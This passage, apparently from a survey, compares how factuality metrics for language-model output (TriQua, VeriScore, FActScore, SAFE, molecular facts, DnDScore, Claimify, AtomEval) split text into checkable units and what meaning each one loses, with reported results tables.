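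The extractor's instructions allow a time, place, cause, method, condition or exception to be a qualifier if it describes when, where, why or how the relation in the base triple holds. A general property of the subject or object should become a separate triple. For example, Leonardo DiCaprio's date of birth should not be a qualifier on the fact that he starred in *Inception*. A qualifier cannot modify another qualifier.

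Negation and words such as "can" and "may" have to stay inside the relation, so the extractor should write (external contractors, have no possible access to, Google Cloud's physical servers). This matters because TriQua scores the base triple and its qualifiers separately. An extractor that broke the rule might turn the earlier invented sentence about Ana Ruiz into (Ruiz, held, elected office) with the qualifier "frequency: never". The source supports the base triple, so the false statement would get half credit.

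The checker reads the base triple and all its qualifiers together. If the evidence does not support the complete fact, the checker lists each part that failed, and a program marks the matching units as unsupported. The base triple counts as one unit and each qualifier as another, giving

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{|\text{supported fact units}|}{|\text{all fact units}|}$$

after the removal of duplicates. Liu and colleagues explain the last step with a sentence about Ronaldo, who played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. The extractor may produce one triple for each trophy, both with the qualifier "played for: Corinthians". That makes four units for three pieces of information, so TriQua counts the repeated qualifier once. The same rule would seem to merge identical qualifiers on unrelated facts, such as "time: 2019" on two different events, although those are separate claims.

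Partial credit also depends on where the extractor puts a detail. In the sentence about Ruiz, the claim that she never held elected office counts as one unsupported unit in both versions below. The extractor could write the sale as (Ana Ruiz, sold a stake in, Norvia) with qualifiers for the amount (40 percent), the buyer (Telcor), the year (2019) and the reason (missed debt payments). The source supports the base triple, the buyer and the year, so the sentence scores 3/6, or 50 percent. If the extractor instead writes (Ana Ruiz, sold, 40 percent of Norvia), the wrong amount makes the base triple false, and the score is 2/5, or 40 percent. Both versions expose all three errors, and both scores lie between the 0 percent from self-contained claims and the 57 percent from the atomic facts that included the cause.

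If Ruiz had never sold any shares, the base triple would be false, and it is unclear whether the qualifier "2019" should then count as supported. Liu and colleagues instruct the checker to list every part that fails, but they give no rule for this case.

### How the three methods compare

Liu and colleagues ran RefChecker, VeriScore and TriQua with the same recent open models, which removes one weakness of the 2024 comparison. They tested the methods on the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, where the human score is the share of supported atomic facts, and on 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact prompts, which cover more varied and abstract subjects. They also used ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 short claims with evidence supplied. The table shows the results with Qwen3.5-397B as the extractor, checker and judge.

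| | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores, biographies | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Average error against human scores | 8.5 points | 9.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Units extracted from LongFact answers | 5,198 | 10,686 | 10,032 |
| LongFact units entailed by the text | 92.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| LongFact units that are self-contained | 91.3% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
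| F1 on ClearFacts | 81.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |

The three methods are close on the biographies. TriQua had the lowest average error with all five models that Liu and colleagues tried, but its lead over RefChecker here is about a quarter of a percentage point. The lead was larger with GPT-OSS-120B, at 7.9 points of average error for TriQua and 10.1 for RefChecker.

TriQua's advantage on the biographies comes from giving partial credit when only part of a fact is right. When Liu and colleagues scored each fact as a whole, qualifiers included, TriQua's average error rose to 9.2 points, worse than either rival. Its error was also higher than VeriScore's with each of the other four models. Separately, leaving duplicates in raised TriQua's error to 8.5. Partial credit was bound to help in this test because the human scores count small atomic facts, so they also give partial credit to a nearly correct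 sentence. Human scores that treated a claim with a wrong date as false might favour VeriScore.

The difference is larger on the LongFact answers, where RefChecker extracted only about half as many units as the other two methods. On the biographies, all three had produced similar numbers (3,253, 3,567 and 3,565). TriQua's LongFact total of 10,032 counts only complete facts as units. Counting its base triples and qualifiers separately gives 15,216 units before duplicates are removed. Liu and colleagues did not measure coverage, so the number of claims RefChecker missed is unknown. But coarser splitting alone would probably have lowered its count on the biographies too, so bare triples seem likely to leave out much of an abstract text.

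The units that RefChecker did extract were also less faithful. The judge model rated 92.9 percent of them as entailed by the text, compared with 97.0 percent for VeriScore and 98.5 percent for TriQua. A second judge, GLM-5, gave lower figures but the same ranking (90.6, 95.7 and 98.1 percent). VeriScore had the highest share of self-contained units, but Liu and colleagues found on inspection that it sometimes added context that the source text did not support.

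These percentages don't count the loss of dates and places, which qualifiers are meant to prevent. The judge's instructions treat "Alice played for Team B" as entailed by "Alice played for Team B in 2008", and allow a unit to drop dates and places as long as its core claim stays the same, but a unit fails if it drops an "if" or a "might". The triple about Trump's presidency would therefore probably pass without its year, and RefChecker's true rate of damaged claims may be higher than 7 percent.

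Qualifiers seem to cause few new errors. About 44 percent of TriQua's facts from the biographies and 39 percent of those from LongFact had at least one qualifier. The Qwen judge found a harmful qualifier, such as one with a misleading label, in 1.3 and 2.2 percent of these facts, respectively. These rates are rough because the two judges agreed only moderately on which qualifiers were harmful.

On ClearFacts, a claim failed if any of its parts failed. TriQua beat RefChecker and VeriScore overall, but the same model scored 86.2 when it checked each claim whole, slightly above its 85.9 with TriQua. Checking claims whole was the best method overall with all five models, and it beat TriQua by 4 points with Qwen3.5-122B. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims from the Qwen3.5-122B run that TriQua had rejected but direct checking had accepted, in agreement with the official label. In 20 cases TriQua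 was too strict about a reasonable paraphrase or inference, and in 4 the decomposition had damaged the claim. In 23 cases the original claim was flawed, for instance because it overstated the evidence, so TriQua was right to reject it and the official label was wrong.

### One event, one participant at a time

A triple always joins two participants. Other measures start from the *predicate*, the verb or noun that names an event, and treat everyone and everything involved in the event as *arguments*, including the time, place and manner. The year of a sale is then an argument, like the seller, and doesn't have to be added as a qualifier.

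Some of these methods put all the arguments in one unit. *Falsesum* (2022) uses tuples such as (Jo, plans to give, Alex, apples), which a system of triples would have to split or squeeze into three slots. It alters these tuples to generate false summaries for training checkers. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) scores summaries by comparing similar tuples. Its measure performed about as well as others of the time, but the test sets were too small to show a significant difference between any of them.

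At the opposite extreme, *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) checks one grammatical link at a time. It uses the arcs that a parser draws between words, such as the one from "coup" to "military" in "military coup". A model judges whether the source supports the relation behind each arc, and the score is the average over all arcs. Strictly, one unsupported arc should make the whole text non-factual, but scoring that way gave very unstable results. A later version, in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), did apply this stricter rule.

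People find arcs hard to judge because they have to know the grammatical labels and consider each arc apart from the rest of the sentence. Goyal and Durrett therefore produced their training labels automatically from paraphrases. On 100 sentence pairs, these labels agreed with manual labels 82 percent of the time. The automatic method wrongly accepted arcs mostly because the source contained the identical arc in a different context.

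Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, kept units of about this size but wrote them as questions and answers that anyone can read. Their method, QASemConsistency, draws on an approach in formal semantics that treats a sentence as a description of events. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes

$$\exists e\,\big(\text{Buying}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e, \text{Mary}) \wedge \text{Theme}(e, \text{book}) \wedge \text{Time}(e, \text{yesterday})\big)$$

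which means that there was a buying event *e*, Mary did it, a book was what she bought, and it happened yesterday. Each part after the first becomes a unit: "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday". Where a triple would name both Mary and the book, each unit here names one and leaves the other as "someone" or "something".

This locates errors more precisely. In one of Cattan and colleagues' examples, a summary states that a man died of measles, while the article reports that he had measles and that the cause of death was still unknown. As a single atomic fact, "The man died of measles" is unsupported, but QASemConsistency separates the death, which the article supports, from its cause, which the article does not. The full summary, which has other errors, scores 7/12 with question-answer pairs and 1/5 with FActScore's claims.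 QASemConsistency produces an average of 6.3 units per sentence, and FActScore produces 4.1. For 27 percent of the predicates, annotators found some units supported and others not.

The questions also make the task manageable for people. Cattan and colleagues had crowdworkers label 3,098 question-answer pairs from summaries, biographies and answers by search engines. Agreement was between 0.67 and about 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In an earlier study, annotators who marked unsupported words in the same collection of summaries reached only 0.35. On 37 pairs of summaries, the scores from question-answer pairs correlated at 0.73 with people's judgments of which summary was more accurate, compared with 0.11 for the marked words. On 16 pairs of biographies, the correlation was 0.67 for FActScore's claims and 0.71 for the question-answer pairs, but the sample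 is too small to show which method is better.

Automating the method adds errors at both steps. The parser that writes the questions and answers scored 75.9 F1 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns. GPT-4o, the best checker in the study, judged between 76 and 82 percent of the pairs correctly, giving the supported and unsupported groups equal weight. Replacing human judgments with GPT-4o's lowered the correlation on the summaries from 0.73 to 0.54.

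Separating the arguments can also hide an error. The shared *e* in the formula shows that all the parts describe the same purchase, but this link is lost when each part becomes its own question. Suppose the source states that Mary bought a book on Monday and John bought a lamp on Tuesday, and a model writes "Mary bought a lamp on Monday." The source supports "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A lamp" and "When did someone buy something? Monday", so the false sentence could get a perfect score. Identical arcs caused a similar problem in Goyal and Durrett's automatic labels. Human annotators can avoid the mistake because they see the whole sentence beside the question, but the smaller checkers that Cattan and colleagues tested are given only the source and one question-answer pair.

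Checking a bare triple catches this error, since nothing in the source supports (Mary, bought, lamp). It would miss the wrong day in "Mary bought a book on Tuesday", because the triple has no slot for the day. TriQua can catch both errors, since its checker reads the complete fact before the program divides it into units for scoring.

Cattan and colleagues describe two further gaps. Their parser does not split off adjectives, so if a text describes John's red car as blue, the unit "What was damaged? John's blue car" fails as a whole, even though his car was damaged. The method also misses connections that a text only implies. It produces the same units whether John misses his train and then arrives late or arrives late and then misses it, although the two orders suggest opposite causes.

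## Claims written as sentences: atomic facts and self-contained claims

A sentence can hold a date, an amount and a negation without a separate slot for each, and people can read it without training. Many measures therefore use short sentences as their units. The hard part is deciding how much of the original text to include in each sentence. "He was a director" doesn't identify the person, but a longer sentence may contain several claims that have to share one verdict. FActScore used very short sentences in 2023, and several later extractors were designed to fix the problems this caused.

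### FActScore's atomic facts

FActScore's extractor uses a program to split the text into sentences, then prompts InstructGPT to break each one into independent facts. Each prompt includes eight worked examples, all about people. Using atomic facts avoids labels for partial support, which *OpenFActScore* describes as subjective. Otherwise, 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences would have needed such labels.

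The extractor never receives the neighbouring sentences, so a pronoun in the text stays a pronoun in the facts. Min and colleagues could accept this because they checked every fact against the Wikipedia page of the person named in the prompt. They reviewed 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when using retrieved passages, and only about two were wrong because the fact depended on missing context.

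The worked examples also teach the model to write overlapping facts. In one about Michael Collins, the first fact is that he became an astronaut. The next repeats this and adds that he was one of the third group, and later ones add that the group was selected, that NASA selected it, and that this happened in 1963. If only the year were wrong, one of these five facts would fail, but if Collins had never been an astronaut, all five would, although the writer arguably made only one mistake. The example also lists as a fact that Collins served as the pilot for Gemini 7, when the original sentence describes him only as the back-up pilot.

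Min and colleagues told their human annotators that when facts overlap, they should judge each one only on the information it adds. Suppose a man won an Academy Award in 2013 and a text calls it a Grammy. The annotators should reject "He won the Grammy Award" but accept "He won the Grammy Award in 2013", because the second sentence adds only the year, which is correct. An automatic checker that reads the second sentence by itself should reject it.

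The annotators could also label a fact "irrelevant" if it depended on something false. One biography claimed that Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, which Wikipedia did not support, so the annotators marked the fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show as irrelevant. Irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator and lowered the score. The automatic checker can only label facts true or false, so it may count the TV show fact as true. The human and automatic scores are therefore calculated somewhat differently, even from identical lists of facts.

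When annotators revised InstructGPT's lists, they split facts in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent, which suggests that the model split too finely more often than too coarsely. But Min and colleagues found the unrevised lists close to the human ones, so they used them for the automatic measure.

### Facts for a web search

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds two steps to FActScore's extractor. A language model first receives each fact with the whole answer and replaces vague references with names, because a search engine cannot resolve a pronoun like "he". This is a form of *decontextualization*, or rewriting a unit so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. The model then decides whether each rewritten fact is relevant to the user's question, and SAFE ignores the irrelevant ones.

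*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found problems with both additions. With GPT-4, the pipeline took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another. The relevance filter removed 11 percent of 211 claims from five texts, and 58 percent of the removed claims were relevant. For example, when a user asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, the filter discarded the construction dates of a castle that the answer gave as an example. Any error in those dates would have gone unchecked. The 58 percent is only a rough figure, because Song and colleagues looked at very few texts and were promoting a competing method.

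SAFE also keeps FActScore's examples about people, which work less well on other kinds of text. It extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". From a text about Longwood House, it produced four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

Song and colleagues' own measure, VeriScore, combines selection, splitting and rewriting in one prompt. The extractor receives a marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the user's question if there is one. It takes claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to fill in names, places and times. Each claim should describe a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." can therefore stay a single claim, whereas FActScore's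 examples encourage a separate fact for each detail.

The prompt excludes opinions, advice, instructions, hypotheticals and personal stories from extraction. If nothing remains, the extractor reports that the sentence contains no verifiable claim. One worked example is a sentence with a quote from the basketball player Kevin Garnett, followed by speculation that NBA history might have gone differently. The extractor should keep only the claim that Garnett said the quoted words.

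Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts, and chose SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments. Song and colleagues had asked them to prefer the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, the same criterion used in VeriScore's extraction prompt. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance filter, which might have removed some trivial claims. The result shows that VeriScore's extractor does its intended job well, but not that the final scores are more accurate.

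Keeping the modifiers makes claims longer and harder to check. In samples of 200, VeriScore's claims from GPT-4's answers to everyday questions averaged 12 words, and FActScore's claims from biographies averaged 7. Some long claims cannot be usefully shortened, such as the claim that a karate victory in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

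When annotators compared 320 VeriScore claims with search results, they found 55 percent supported and 3 percent contradicted. The remaining 42 percent were inconclusive, nearly always because the results did not cover some part of the claim. Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading whole web pages and searching again. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, and could not resolve the other 13. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true claim with one obscure detail can lower the score.

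### How much context to add

Replacing a pronoun with a name is not enough if several people share the name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A claim that gives only her name could be judged correct because of a page about a different Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her birth date and club too would identify her more precisely, but few pages that could confirm the medal would also mention those details.

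Gunjal and Durrett define a *molecular fact* by two criteria. *Decontextuality* requires the rewritten claim to mean the same on its own as the original claim did in its context. *Minimality* then selects among all the rewrites that meet this condition. If *M* is the set of such rewrites and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite *m*, the best choice is

$$m^{*} = \underset{m \in M}{\arg\max}\ |E(m)|$$

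which is the rewrite that the largest number of documents support. For a man named Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him are likely to confirm it.

In practice, the method relies on GPT-4 Turbo's memory instead of counting documents. The model first identifies the claim's main subject and judges whether other people or things have the same name. If so, it chooses a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession, birth year or location. With a second prompt, the method then adds that detail to the claim, using the original answer as context. It assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous.

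Gunjal and Durrett tested it on 726 claims from biographies of people with namesakes. A checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, relied on the right person's page. The table compares plain atomic facts with three kinds of rewriting. "Simple rewriting" uses a prompt that puts fewer limits on the added context. The last two columns come from a manual review of 25 claims.

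| Form of claim | Average words | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims | Still ambiguous | Too much context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | not reviewed | not reviewed |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 76% | 0% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 24% | 24% |
| Simple rewriting | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 28% | 56% |

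All three kinds of rewriting helped. Simple rewriting gave the most correct verdicts overall, but molecular facts gave more correct verdicts on unsupported claims and less often contained superfluous context. Even with molecular facts, the checker was wrong about most of the unsupported claims, so naming the right person was not enough for it to judge them reliably.

Superfluous context can make a correct fact fail. Suppose the original fact is that an album came out in 2018, and the rewrite calls it the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. If a page confirms the year but doesn't describe the album as a compilation, it no longer supports the whole claim, and the score makes the year look wrong.

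To measure this risk, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported a fact but omitted one of the details that rewriting had added. They started with 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and manually reviewed the cases where rewriting made a supported fact unsupported. Unnecessary context caused this change in 9.6 percent of claims with simple rewriting and 1.7 percent with SAFE's rewriting. These are the percentages of claims that could fail this way, and fewer would fail in practice because real sources would sometimes include the added detail. A biography with dozens of facts could still contain several such claims.

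### Checking a unit together with its context

Splitting and decontextualization work against each other. Splitting isolates one piece of information, while decontextualization adds others, each of which is also a claim. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses the example of a false biography that describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting this sentence gives three facts: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false, so the sentence scores 2/3.

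If a model then adds context to each fact, all three mention the 1930s, and the score falls to zero. The wording "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" doesn't show whether the claim being checked is about his job, his influence or the decade. If the model instead adds context before splitting, it inserts "an American filmmaker" into the original sentence. Splitting the result gives four claims, three of them true, so the score is 3/4, partly because of a description that the original sentence did not contain. The same description can be counted again for each further sentence about Tarantino.

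Wanner and colleagues solve this by keeping both versions of each unit. Their extractor, DnD, produces a short claim and a self-contained version of it in one step. The DnDScore checker receives the source and both versions but must judge only the short one. It can therefore use the longer version to identify "he" while checking only whether he was a director.

They compared several strategies on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. The checker was always a small LLaMA model from 2023. The table gives the average percentage of supported units.

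| What the checker judges | Extra context for the checker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short facts, from splitting only | none | 33.0 |
| Short facts, from splitting only | original sentence | 41.5 |
| Facts with context added after splitting | none | 46.0 |
| Short facts, from splitting only | the same fact with context added | 46.4 |
| Facts split from a sentence with context already added | none | 44.6 |
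| Facts split from a sentence with context already added | that full sentence | 61.5 |
| DnD's short claims | none | 35.9 |
| DnD's self-contained claims | none | 47.7 |
| DnD's short claims | self-contained version | 51.6 |

The scores for the same biographies range from 33.0 to 61.5, partly because of repeated context. When Wanner and colleagues filtered out duplicate units and checked the rest without extra context, the score for the strategy that adds context before splitting fell by 3.7 points, more than for any other strategy. But the number of units cannot explain the gap between DnD's short claims with and without context, because both scores come from the same list.

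Giving the checker the self-contained version changed 17 percent of its verdicts on DnD's short claims, nearly all from unsupported to supported. The added context probably clarified who or what many claims were about. But the self-contained version usually repeats the claim under test, and a small model might treat that repetition as evidence. Wanner and colleagues did not compare the scores with human labels, so the higher scores may not be more accurate.

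The examples also show both benefits and risks of adding context. The checker accepted the claim that the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for "the school's newspaper", but rejected it once the context identified the school as Wesleyan University. In another case, the extractor gave the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, so the self-contained claim failed. DnDScore still accepted the true statement that he began his wrestling career.

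Ignoring errors in the context is useful when the extractor made them, but not when they come from the text being tested. One example that Wanner and colleagues present as a success is the claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family. The added context calls him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, but he is Carl Philip's brother-in-law. If the biography made that mistake, DnDScore would catch it only when another unit stated the relationship.

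### When the text has more than one meaning

The extractors above always choose one interpretation of an ambiguous sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that can decline to choose. The paper also criticizes molecular facts for using the model's memory to resolve ambiguous names, since this may add information that the text doesn't support.

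Claimify takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences and puts each sentence through three stages. In the first stage, *selection*, a model keeps the sentence, discards it or removes its unverifiable parts. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a statement about the speed of a neutron star but keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second. The model makes this decision three times, and the sentence moves to the next stage only if at least two of the three results contain verifiable content.

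The next stage, *disambiguation*, looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows more than one reading. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, readers would probably agree that each did one, so Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that clear. If the context only calls the companies "environmental pioneers", Claimify discards the whole sentence. Again, at least two of three attempts must succeed.

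The model splits the sentence into self-contained claims only in the last stage, *decomposition*. It can put inferred information in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". This partly addresses the problem DnDScore identifies, because a reader can see which words the extractor added. But a checker still needs a rule for claims in which only the bracketed part is wrong.

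Skipping an ambiguous sentence avoids checking a claim that the writer may not have made, but it can also discard clear information. Claimify rejected a sentence about solar power because it contained a prediction for "10 years from now" without giving the current year, and because it was unclear whether CNN or the writer had made the prediction. This also discarded the sentence's checkable claim that solar power emits no greenhouse gas. Such losses seem uncommon, since only about 1 percent of otherwise usable sentences failed at this stage in Metropolitansky and Larson's test on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot.

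### What selection leaves out

Selection removes far more than disambiguation does. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on the Copilot answers. Their three annotators judged that about 63 percent of the sentences contained a factual claim.

| Extractor | Units | Factual sentences with no unit | Other sentences with at least one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 32.2% | 2.1% |
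| Claimify | 12,533 | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 0.5% | 93.5% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 0.4% | 97.3% |

DnD and SAFE extract something from almost every sentence, whether or not anyone could verify it. VeriScore instead skips nearly a third of the sentences with factual claims. Claimify comes closest to the annotators' decisions, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The percentages exclude sentences that Claimify rejected as ambiguous, so those don't count as omissions. One annotator was also a study author and settled the disagreements.

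People need practice to agree on what is verifiable. In the first practice round, the annotators' agreement was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It rose to 0.72 in the final round, after two rounds of practice and discussion. Whoever writes an extractor's instructions decides the same borderline cases in advance, and someone else could reasonably decide them differently.

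These decisions change the score because they change its denominator. Suppose an answer contains eight true statements, two false ones, and five opinions or pieces of advice. An extractor that takes everything produces 15 units, and if the checker finds no support for the opinions and advice, the score is 8/15, or 53 percent. An extractor that takes only verifiable claims produces ten units and a score of 80 percent. The second score is fairer to a writer who was asked for opinions. But the second extractor also skips harmful advice, so an answer about diabetes could make eight correct statements, advise the reader to stop taking insulin, and score 100 percent.

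Vague writing can go unchecked in the same way. Claimify discards a statement that many archaeological discoveries in this century have changed our understanding of history, because it does not specify which discoveries. It also discards a warning that some organisms may not survive much longer without conservation, because the warning is speculative. The check therefore covers less of the text from a model that writes in generalities and predictions than from one that gives names and figures.

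VeriScore extracts very few claims from some kinds of text. It averaged 2.08 claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, 0.92 from its answers to prompts that users had shared from ChatGPT, and 0.03 from its stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a story's score would typically depend on a single claim.

### Statements in tools for retrieval-based systems

Tools that measure grounding in retrieved documents use similar extractors. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit that Es, James and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompts a language model with the user's question and the system's answer to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. The model then checks each statement against the retrieved passages, and RAGAS reports the factual precision as "faithfulness". A later version of the prompt specifies fully understandable statements without pronouns.

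Including the question lets the extractor turn a fragment into a complete statement. If a user asks when a bridge opened and the system answers "In 1932", the extractor can write "The bridge opened in 1932". But the statement may pick up a mistake from the question. If the user asks when the mayor opened the bridge, but it was the governor who opened it, the statement "The mayor opened the bridge in 1932" is false even though the system gave the right year. VeriScore's prompt includes instructions not to take claims from the question but also to relate each claim to it, so it does not entirely avoid this problem.

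Rules for selecting verifiable content may also need to change for grounding. An employee might ask a company's search tool how to claim travel expenses and receive the answer "Submit the form within 30 days." VeriScore's rules would exclude this sentence as an instruction, and Claimify would probably discard it as a recommendation. Yet the deadline can be checked against the company's policy document and may be the most important part of the answer.

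## Meaning that is lost when a sentence is split

An extractor can write clear, complete sentences and still change what a text means. It can safely split "The firm sold its ships and closed its office" into two claims, but not "The firm sold its ships or closed its office", because the writer of the second sentence never claimed that both things happened. Splitting can also lose meaning that depends on several sentences together, as when a text combines true statements into a false account.

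### A test for a lossless split

One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. When an extractor splits a sentence *s* into units *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the split loses nothing and adds nothing if

$$u_1 \wedge \dots \wedge u_n \models s \qquad \text{and} \qquad s \models u_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "entails". The units together must entail the sentence, and the sentence must entail each unit. The table applies this test to the most obvious way of splitting eight sentences.

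| Sentence | Units | Do the units entail the sentence? | Does the sentence entail each unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sold its ships and closed its office. | It sold its ships; it closed its office | yes | yes |
| The firm did not both sell its ships and close its office. | It did not sell its ships; it did not close its office | yes | no |
| The firm sold its ships or closed its office. | It sold its ships; it closed its office | yes | no |
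| If the firm loses the case, it will close. | It will lose the case; it will close | disputed | no |
| Only Telcor made a bid. | Telcor made a bid | no | yes |
| Most members are retired and vote. | Most members are retired; most members vote | no | yes |
| The bridge closed because a cable snapped. | The bridge closed; a cable snapped | no | yes |
| Mozart died before he finished his Requiem. | Mozart died; Mozart finished his Requiem | no | no |

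Splitting the sentence with "most" fails because two majorities may overlap only a little. If 60 of 100 members are retired and 60 vote, as few as 20 may be retired members who vote. The entry for "if" is disputed because textbook logic accepts the inference, but in ordinary speech "if" usually implies a connection that the two units leave out. Splitting a sentence with "before" can fail in two ways, because the units lose the order of events and the original sentence doesn't always imply that the second event happened.

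The two kinds of failure affect the score differently. If the units don't entail the sentence, part of its meaning goes unchecked, so a sentence that wrongly joins two true statements with "because" scores 100 percent. If the sentence doesn't entail a unit, the score counts a claim the text didn't make. If a firm sold its ships but kept its office, for example, the "or" sentence is true but scores 50 percent. Hu and colleagues' list of extractor errors includes omitted context and altered meaning. The entailment rates that Liu and colleagues reported for TriQua and its rivals measure only whether the text entails each unit, not whether the units together entail the text.

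An extractor can avoid losing meaning by keeping "The bridge closed because a cable snapped" as one unit, but some definitions of a good unit rule this out. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammar parser to flag units that are not "atomic", and counts any adverbial clause as a fault. Clauses that begin with "if", "because" or "before" are usually adverbial, so the program splits them off. The extractor is also prompted to split "A because B" into A and B. This standard therefore treats a unit that keeps the causal link as an error, and corrects it by replacing it with two units that lose the link.

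### Negation, time, quantity and "only"

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a unit with a subject, a relation, an object and a separate set of modifiers that can change whether a statement is true. These modifiers can include negation, time, place, quantity, comparison, rank and words such as "only". They designed AtomEval to study attacks on fact-checking models, in which someone rewrites a false claim until the model stops rejecting it. Such an attack should count only if the rewrite still makes the same false claim.

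One example is the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, when the evidence gives 2007. A rewrite that changes 2010 to 2007 passes the checker, but mainly because it corrects the error. An extractor that drops the year has a similar effect, since the rest of the claim is true.

AtomEval checks a rewritten claim against the original. It extracts units from the original claim and turns each one back into a sentence. A small language model checks whether the rewrite entails that sentence, and separate rules compare dates, months, quantities and words such as "only". The rewrite is valid if every unit passes.

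Prompting alone did not make models extract claims reliably. Cen and colleagues annotated 2,400 claims and rewrites by hand, used 2,000 to train an extractor based on Llama-3-8B, and tested it on the other 400. It handled 94 percent correctly, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4.1 and 51 percent for Llama without the extra training, both of which were only prompted. The comparison favours the trained model, which had learned the annotators' conventions. They also divided the texts at random, so versions of the same claim could appear in both training and testing. Still, GPT-4.1 got about a third of these short claims wrong, which is a concern because most factuality measures rely on prompted extractors.

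The structured units helped detect changes in meaning. In a separate sample of 400 rewrites, human annotators found that 220 had lost or changed the original claim. The percentages Cen and colleagues report imply that the full method wrongly accepted 40 of these 220. A version that judged the texts directly, without extracting units, wrongly accepted 110. Its F1 was 73.4, compared with 87.2 for the full method. So splitting a claim can preserve its meaning if the format has a place for the words that the meaning depends on.

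The largest effect came from rewrites that deliberately removed or weakened details. Mistral-7B wrote such versions of 375 false claims, and 294 of them (78.4 percent) changed the verdict of a checker based on Gemma-7B. AtomEval accepted only one of the 294 as still making the original claim, which reduces the success rate to 0.27 percent. The reduction was much smaller for one set of complex rewrites by GPT-4.1, tested on a different checker, where the success rate fell from 57.1 to 51.7 percent.

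A repair test gives more direct evidence that the missing details mattered. Cen and colleagues took 40 rewrites of false claims that had got past a checker but failed AtomEval's test, and had GPT-4.1 restore what was missing or changed. The checker then rejected 31 of the 40 repaired versions.

Measures of overall similarity detect few of these losses. When GPT-4.1 wrote the versions with details removed, 41.1 percent changed the Gemma checker's verdict. Requiring a minimum similarity to the original claim lowered this only to 40.3 percent, while AtomEval's test lowered it to 2.1 percent. Tran and colleagues use a similar kind of similarity score to measure the fidelity of their units, so it may miss the loss of a date or the word "only".

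Cen and colleagues don't report separate accuracy for negation, time or any other kind of modifier, so the 94 percent could hide a weakness in one of them. They also warn that the extractor may struggle with complex *scope*, meaning which part of a sentence a word applies to. A set of modifiers has no order, so "not" and "all" could represent either "not all members voted" or "all members did not vote" (nobody voted). The two are easier to distinguish in a sentence.

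### Numerical claims

Real claims about numbers often combine several amounts, conditions and comparisons. *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 such claims from 45 fact-checking organizations, each labelled true, false or conflicting. The paper compares searching for evidence with the whole claim and with two kinds of decomposition, both produced by GPT-3.5. ClaimDecomp splits the claim into yes/no questions, and Program-FC splits it into a series of statements to verify. A trained classifier then predicts the verdict. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

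| Type of claim | Whole claim | Program-FC | ClaimDecomp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 49.6 | 52.2 | 53.3 |
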